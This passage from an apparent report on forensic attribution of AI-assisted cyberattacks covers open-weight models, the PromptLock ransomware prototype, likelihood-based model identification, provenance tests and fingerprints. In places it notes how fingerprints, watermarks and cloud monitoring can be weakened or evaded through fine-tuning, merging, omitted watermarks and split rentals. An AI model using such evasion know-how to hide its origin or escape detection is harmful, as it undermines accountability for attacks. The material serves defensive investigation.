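After the tests included a closely related model, the probability fell to 48 percent. A civil claim that depended on identifying the model would then fail, but an intelligence analyst could still report a roughly even chance. The analyst could also use secret sources that a prosecutor might be unable or unwilling to reveal in court.

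A public attribution may never lead to a trial. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 cyber operations attributed to states and found fairly strong technical attribution but almost no legal consequences or compensation. Attribution in those cases concerned the people or states responsible. Identifying the AI model as well would usually add little to a government's decision about how to respond.

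Probably no court has ruled on which AI model assisted an attack, or on whether stylometry can identify the model, although sealed or unreported decisions may exist. In the ChatGPT warrant case, investigators already knew which service the suspect used and needed only the account. The New York Times case is about copyright, and the dispute over Recchio's chats was about the privacy of legal research.

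A criminal case may not produce such a ruling soon, because US law against computer intrusion does not require prosecutors to prove which software the attacker used. They can use the provider's log to identify the defendant without asking the jury to decide anything about the model. A court would be more likely to have to decide the question if a victim sued an AI company for the damage from an attack, since the victim would have to prove that the company's model was involved and contributed to the harm.

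## Open-weight models

Warrants and preservation requests help only if some company has the records. With an *open-weight model*, the attacker may be the only one who has them. Anyone can download the model's parameters, called *weights*, and run the model on their own hardware without an account or key. The developer then doesn't receive the prompts, so it has no logs of them to search.

### Where the model ran

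An attacker can run the weights on their own computer, run them on hardware rented from a cloud company, or send requests to a service that hosts the model. The surviving records differ a lot:

| | Own computer | Rented hardware | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Only on the attacker's machine | On the rented machine; the cloud company normally doesn't read them | In the service's logs, while it keeps them |
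| Identity | No outside record of the model's use | Customer's name, payment details, login addresses | Account, payment details, network addresses |
| Network data | None between the attacker and the model | Connections to and from the machine | Requests to the service |
| Download of the weights | Perhaps at the download site | Perhaps at the download site; the cloud company may also see a large transfer | The attacker downloads nothing |

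If the model ran on the attacker's own computer, investigators need to seize the machine or find its files exposed online. The files may include session records, logs from the program that ran the model, and the weights themselves. If a hash of the weights file matches a published one, it identifies the model. A download site such as Hugging Face may have a record of which accounts or network addresses fetched the file. For a popular model, that list would be far too long to pick out a suspect, and it would miss anyone who got a copy elsewhere, but it could help investigators check a suspect they already have.

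An attack is easier to trace when the attacker runs the model on a rented machine. If the attack traffic came from that machine, the victim's logs contain its IP address, and the cloud company can look up who was renting it at the time. The prompts may still be on the machine's disk, but the company may wipe the disk soon after the rental ends, so investigators need to ask for a copy quickly.

Using a hosted open-weight model leaves much the same records as using a closed one. The LameHug malware, for example, contained Hugging Face keys. But investigators may have many more possible hosts to contact, including small companies that resell access.

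Some of those companies are in countries where investigators have little power. A US warrant can't compel a company that has no connection to the United States. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without government approval. The US and China have a legal assistance treaty, but requests under it are slow, and either government can refuse them on security grounds. These limits are a practical obstacle in several of the cases above, where recovered files pointed to DeepSeek's own service.

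### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. According to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025), the program contained fixed prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model generated short Lua scripts, which PromptLock ran to search, copy and encrypt the victim's files. PromptLock accessed the model through Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models.

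ESET therefore knew the model from the start. But it learned two days after the announcement that PromptLock was a research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues had built it to show that a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack. ESET then said publicly that the program was a proof of concept from the NYU team's study (The Hacker News, 2025).

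Investigators couldn't have told from the model's name whether a university researcher or a criminal wrote the program, because anyone could download gpt-oss-20b and either was about equally likely to use it. OpenAI had built the model but wasn't running it, so there was no account to look up. The prompts inside the program were probably a better lead, because investigators could compare them with the researchers' code and paper.

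Reports that PromptLock used a "local" model could also mislead investigators about where to look. Infosecurity Magazine explains that the program could connect through a tunnel to a remote server that already had the model loaded, so the attacker didn't need to put a file of several gigabytes on the victim's computer. In a real attack, that server might belong to the attacker or be rented, and its address would help investigators more than the model's name.

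### Why the weights are hard to name

Investigators can't identify an open-weight model just because the commercial providers found no match in their logs, since that result leaves a mix of other possibilities. Investigators need positive evidence, which is difficult to find when there are so many candidates.

A hosted model normally has a version name that its provider controls. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can change them and publish the result under a new name. Besides fine-tuning a model, people can *merge* several models, usually by combining their parameters in chosen proportions. They can also compress a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits (*quantization*) or by removing parts of it (*pruning*). A lightly compressed copy usually behaves much like the original, so confusing the two may not matter. But a merged model is derived from at least two others, so there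 may be no single answer to which model the attacker used. The "uncensored" model that a Spanish-speaking attacker turned to in the Talos study may well have been one of these modified copies.

Cebrian and colleagues argue that checking every candidate is infeasible. They also estimate that there would be about a million possible models if people could fine-tune each open model on up to two datasets, and that this number doubles in a little over four months. But by their own estimate, comparing a text of 100,000 tokens with all the known models in their data would take only minutes on the world's fastest supercomputer. A recovered script is usually far shorter than that, and investigators could start with the most popular models. The computation becomes impractical mainly if someone wants to check all the text that a country's LLM users produce. For a single attack, the more serious problem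 is a privately modified model that isn't on anyone's list.

Two models can also behave alike without one being a modified copy of the other. A model can pick up another's style by training on its outputs, which is called *distillation*. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) reports that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own modified copy.

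### Comparing how probable each model makes a text

Published weights do have one big advantage for investigators, who can run the candidates themselves. They can feed each one the recovered text and read off the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, but the product soon becomes tiny, so it is easier to add logarithms:

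log P(text | M) = log p(token 1 | M) + log p(token 2 | token 1, M) + …

Suppose a ransom note begins "All your files are locked". Treating each word as one token, two models might give these probabilities:

| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| your | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| files | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| are | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| locked | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| **Product** | **0.0042** | **0.00028** |
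| **Sum of natural logs** | **−5.47** | **−8.18** |

The log probabilities of the words differ by 2.71, so the words are about e^2.71 ≈ 15 times as probable under A as under B. Most of the difference comes from "locked", and "are" contributes nothing.

Small differences in log-probability add up over a longer text. If A has an average advantage over B of 0.05 per token, the total difference over 300 tokens is 15, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3 million. But if B is a fine-tuned copy of A and the average advantage is only 0.005, the ratio is about 4.5. Investigators can therefore get very strong evidence for a family of models while learning little about which member the attacker used.

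Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, tested this kind of comparison on Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen. They gave each model the first 30 tokens of 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages and had it write 300-token versions. The test wrongly credited a model with another model's text at most 2 percent of the time. It failed to recognize a model's own text at most 4 percent of the time, except for Llama 3, where it failed on 14 percent of news articles and 10 percent of Wikipedia passages. It never failed to recognize Llama 2's text, so a test can mistake one model for a related model much more often than the reverse.

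These are good results, but this was a closed-set test with only four candidates, and the researchers knew how each text began.

Radvand and colleagues also have a test for a single model against any other source, which is closer to a real case. It compares the text's average surprisal, a measure of how improbable the words are under the model, with the average expected for the model's own writing. If the model wrote the text, the two averages should be close. With false positives held to 1 percent or less, the test correctly identified between 72 and 100 percent of the models' texts, depending on the model and the type of writing. The worst result was for Qwen on Wikipedia passages, where facts leave less room for a distinctive choice of words. However, the other source in this experiment was always human, so the results don't show whether the test can distinguish between closely related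 models.

The same comparison is possible for some closed models, because their APIs report token probabilities. For others, Radvand and colleagues propose sampling the next token many times and counting how often each token appears. About 1,000 samples per position worked nearly as well as exact probabilities in most of their settings, but a 300-token text would need about 300,000 samples. Downloaded weights can be tested without this sampling, and they also stay available.

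### Unknown prompts and settings

The calculation above left out the attacker's prompt. Suppose the prompt told the model to use the word "locked", and both models would then have given the word a probability of 0.5. The likelihood ratio falls from 15 to 3, because the word reflects the attacker's choice and no longer distinguishes the models.

Ideally, investigators would try many plausible prompts and average the resulting probabilities, weighted by how likely each prompt is. In practice, they would have to guess which prompts are likely, and the harness may have added its own instructions.

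*Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) describes EchoPrompt, a method that could partly substitute for provider logs. EchoPrompt puts a generic assistant-style prompt before the text and measures the text's log-probability under a model trained to follow instructions. It then subtracts the log-probability under a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant. This reduces the effect of phrases that are likely under any model. However, EchoPrompt is meant to detect AI writing and would need separate tests before being used to identify which model wrote a text.

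The comparison also depends on the model's settings. A lower *temperature* makes a model choose its most likely words more often. If a model has two options with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, halving the temperature changes them to about 69 and 31 percent. Some programs also exclude unlikely words, so a single unusual word, which the attacker may have added by hand, could rule out a model under one setting and not under another. A careful investigator would repeat the comparison with several settings and report the range of results, since a ratio that holds only at one temperature is weak evidence.

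Models also divide text into tokens differently. One may treat a word as a single token while another splits it into three, so the average probability per token can favor the wrong model. Investigators should compare the probability of the whole text, or score both models using the same division into tokens.

### Whether one model descends from another

If investigators find an unfamiliar model on an attacker's machine, they may want to know which published model it came from. The best evidence is its weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that training starts from random weights, so chance determines which of a model's many internal units ends up with which function. This arrangement differs between models trained separately, but a fine-tuned copy usually keeps its parent's.

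One test for whether two models are related matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matching units are in the same positions. It found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models built on the Llama 2 design. It still worked on a model trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used in Llama 2's original training. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

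Some deliberate changes to the weights can defeat this version, so Zhu and colleagues developed another that first realigns the units. It gave values near zero, which indicate strong evidence of a relationship, for every related pair they tried, including those in which they had retrained whole layers from scratch. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. A cutoff of 0.01 would therefore wrongly link about 1 in 100 unrelated pairs.

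Neither version detects distillation. A new model trained only on Llama's answers would count as independent because it inherited none of Llama's weights. That is correct if the question is whose weights the attacker used, but it means that a test of weights and a test of style can give different results without either being wrong.

Investigators can often send prompts to a suspect model but can't copy it, for example when a criminal service sells access to it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposes a test for this situation. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, a possible parent and a set of unrelated models, and compares only the first token of each reply.

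Suppose the suspicious model agrees with the possible parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts, and with the closest unrelated model on 1,200. The gap of 10 percentage points is nearly eight times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 prompts, the same gap would be about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95 percent of the relationships the test reported were real (its *precision*), and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real relationships (its *recall*). Using more prompts improved recall but eventually reduced precision, because the test began to detect small similarities between models that had no common ancestor.

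Precision depends heavily on the choice of unrelated models. With only four, chosen at random, it fell to 55 percent on one collection and below 10 percent on the more varied one. If the suspicious model specializes in code, investigators need other coding models for comparison, or ordinary coding habits will look like signs of a shared origin. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and Nikolić and colleagues did not test attempts to hide a model's origin, which would probably make an attacker harder to catch.

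### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues use a trace that doesn't depend on resemblance, which is the order of the training data. Models assign slightly higher probability to recent training examples than to earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order is random and an unrelated model's probabilities shouldn't correlate with it. If a suspect model assigns higher probability to the later examples in Llama's training than to the earlier ones, it very likely descends from Llama.

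The correlations were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become clear over many examples. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned copies of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have produced such a strong result at most about once in 100 million tries. The three copies with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the changes that obscured their origin, intentionally or not, had also reduced their quality. The test also suggested that the documentation of one Pythia model that researchers often use names the wrong training data.

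The method can work on text alone, which is what a victim is more likely to have. One version counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens, so it might suit a network of fake news sites but not a ransom note. Another version repeats the last part of the model's training with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the recovered text is unusually probable under the original model. For OLMo 2 models, 640 tokens gave typical p-values of 0.006 for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger. However, the results varied a lot, and about a quarter of the tests on the larger model had p-values of 0.06 or more.

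Fine-tuning weakens this version of the test. In experiments with very small models, the test lost its power to identify a copy once the copy had received further training equal to about 1 percent of the original training. The test also requires the order in which the model saw its training data, which few developers publish. Meta or Alibaba could run the test internally, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's report of the result, much as they do when a provider searches its own logs. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles, so that others can check the result.

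### Fingerprints added before release

A developer can also mark a model before publishing it, to help identify it later. The usual method is to train the model to give a particular reply to a secret question that nobody would normally ask. If an unknown model gives the same reply, it probably descends from the marked one. Most of this research is about protecting copyright, but investigators could use the same marks.

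Whether a mark survives depends on the method and on what people do to the model:

| Change to the model | Results |
|---|---|
| Quantization | *Prompt2Fingerprint* marks remained effective |
| Fine-tuning | Most *Prompt2Fingerprint* models kept their marks after training on either of two datasets; *ForgetMark* marks faded as updates accumulated |
| Merging | *ForgetMark* held up well across many proportions; an older method, Chain&Hash, weakened quickly |
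| Pruning | *CTCC* found that ProFlingo, another earlier method, did poorly |

The tests in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), *ForgetMark* (2026) and *CTCC* (2025) come from researchers proposing their own marks, so independent tests might be less favorable. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken or erase a mark.

A thorough test must cover many combinations of changes. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) merges each marked model with another in 36 ways, using four methods and nine proportions, and also tries two levels of compression and different instructions to the model. The secret questions should also look like normal text, or the operator of a criminal service might notice them. In *FPEdit*'s (2025) tests, an earlier method, UTF, kept working at every merging proportion, but its questions looked nothing like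 normal text. FPEdit's own questions are about as predictable as ordinary ones.

The main limitation for most victims is that a secret question has to be put to the running model, which they can't do if all they have is a phishing email. The text itself can carry a watermark, but if the developer's software adds it, anyone who runs the weights themselves can leave it out. Developers can try to train a watermark into the weights instead, but Kuditipudi and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning often destroyed such watermarks.

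### What a name is still worth

Identifying an open-weight model can help investigators decide where to look next, though it doesn't let anyone close the attacker's account, and the developer can't recall the copies. Investigators can ask the companies that host those weights to search their logs, and the model's size may suggest where it ran. A model with 20 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 10 gigabytes and fits on a good home computer. One with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes, so an attacker who used it probably rented hardware or used a hosted service, and the company that provided it may have a record.

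Identifying the model can also help investigators link attacks. If 20 percent of attackers use the same popular model, finding it in two attacks gives a likelihood ratio of at most 5 in favor of a single attacker. If only 1 in 1,000 attackers uses a particular private fine-tune, the ratio could be as high as 1,000. Modifying a model makes it hard to name, but can also make its user easier to track if investigators can recognize the same modified copy in both attacks.

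Pasquini and colleagues note that defenders who know the attacker's model and harness can test their defenses against that combination. Open weights make this easier, because a company can run the same model against a copy of its own network without a provider's safeguards blocking the test. The model's developer can also study which safeguards failed and try to improve the next release.

### Records kept by cloud companies

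Several proposals would require cloud companies to keep better records of who rents their hardware. The most common is a *know-your-customer* (KYC) rule, based on the checks banks run. The US Commerce Department proposed one for foreign customers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

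The US government has since attached KYC conditions to some exports of AI chips, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

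*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes much further, proposing that cloud companies log all access and use under verified identities, report suspicious activity, and refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified customers. Regulators would inspect the records.

These proposals mostly target people who train powerful models or evade export controls, and many would miss an ordinary cyberattack. Suppose a rule applies to customers who use more than 10,000 chip-hours. An attacker who rents eight chips for five days uses only 960. A lower threshold would catch more attackers but also many students and small companies. Customers can also split their work among several cloud companies or countries, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

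Keeping the customer's verified identity, the rental times and the machine's network addresses for about a year would probably be enough for attribution. These records take up little space. If each rental needs a kilobyte, 10 million rentals fit in 10 gigabytes. Checking identities would cost more, especially for small companies, and attackers could still use stolen accounts or pay someone else to pass the check.

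Monitoring what customers do with the hardware is harder to justify. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider even KYC rules for cloud companies incompatible with some privacy rules. It adds that inspecting the content when customers run their own models might require advances in *confidential computing*, which protects data during processing. A cloud company could instead use classifiers to look for unusual patterns of computing, but an attacker's use of a model may look much like anyone else's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

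Researchers also have reasons to object to monitoring by cloud companies. A company that watched for ransomware would probably have flagged the NYU team's prototype, and cloud companies might suspend the accounts of scientists who study dangerous behavior in models. Many researchers also use open-weight models so they can work with private data and repeat experiments without a company's permission. Recording who rented a machine would interfere with this work much less than recording their prompts.

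### Marking every released model

Governments could also ask developers to put a fingerprint in every model they release. This would cost much less than monitoring all rented hardware, but Nikolić and colleagues warn that changing a model's training to mark it may reduce its quality. Fingerprints would also complicate research, since scientists would be studying the behavior of models that contain hidden responses.

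Someone would also have to keep the secret questions. If only the developer knows them, outsiders have to trust its answer. Publishing them would let anyone check a model, but would also let anyone try to train the mark out. The tests of descent by Zhu, Nikolić and their colleagues don't require a mark, so it may be better to fund a public archive of released weights and improve those tests first.

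An ordinary fingerprint would be the same in every copy, so it would identify the model but not the person who downloaded it. A developer could give each person a differently marked copy, but would then have to register everyone who wanted the model. If one of them shared their copy and a stranger used it in an attack, the mark would identify the person who shared it instead of the attacker.
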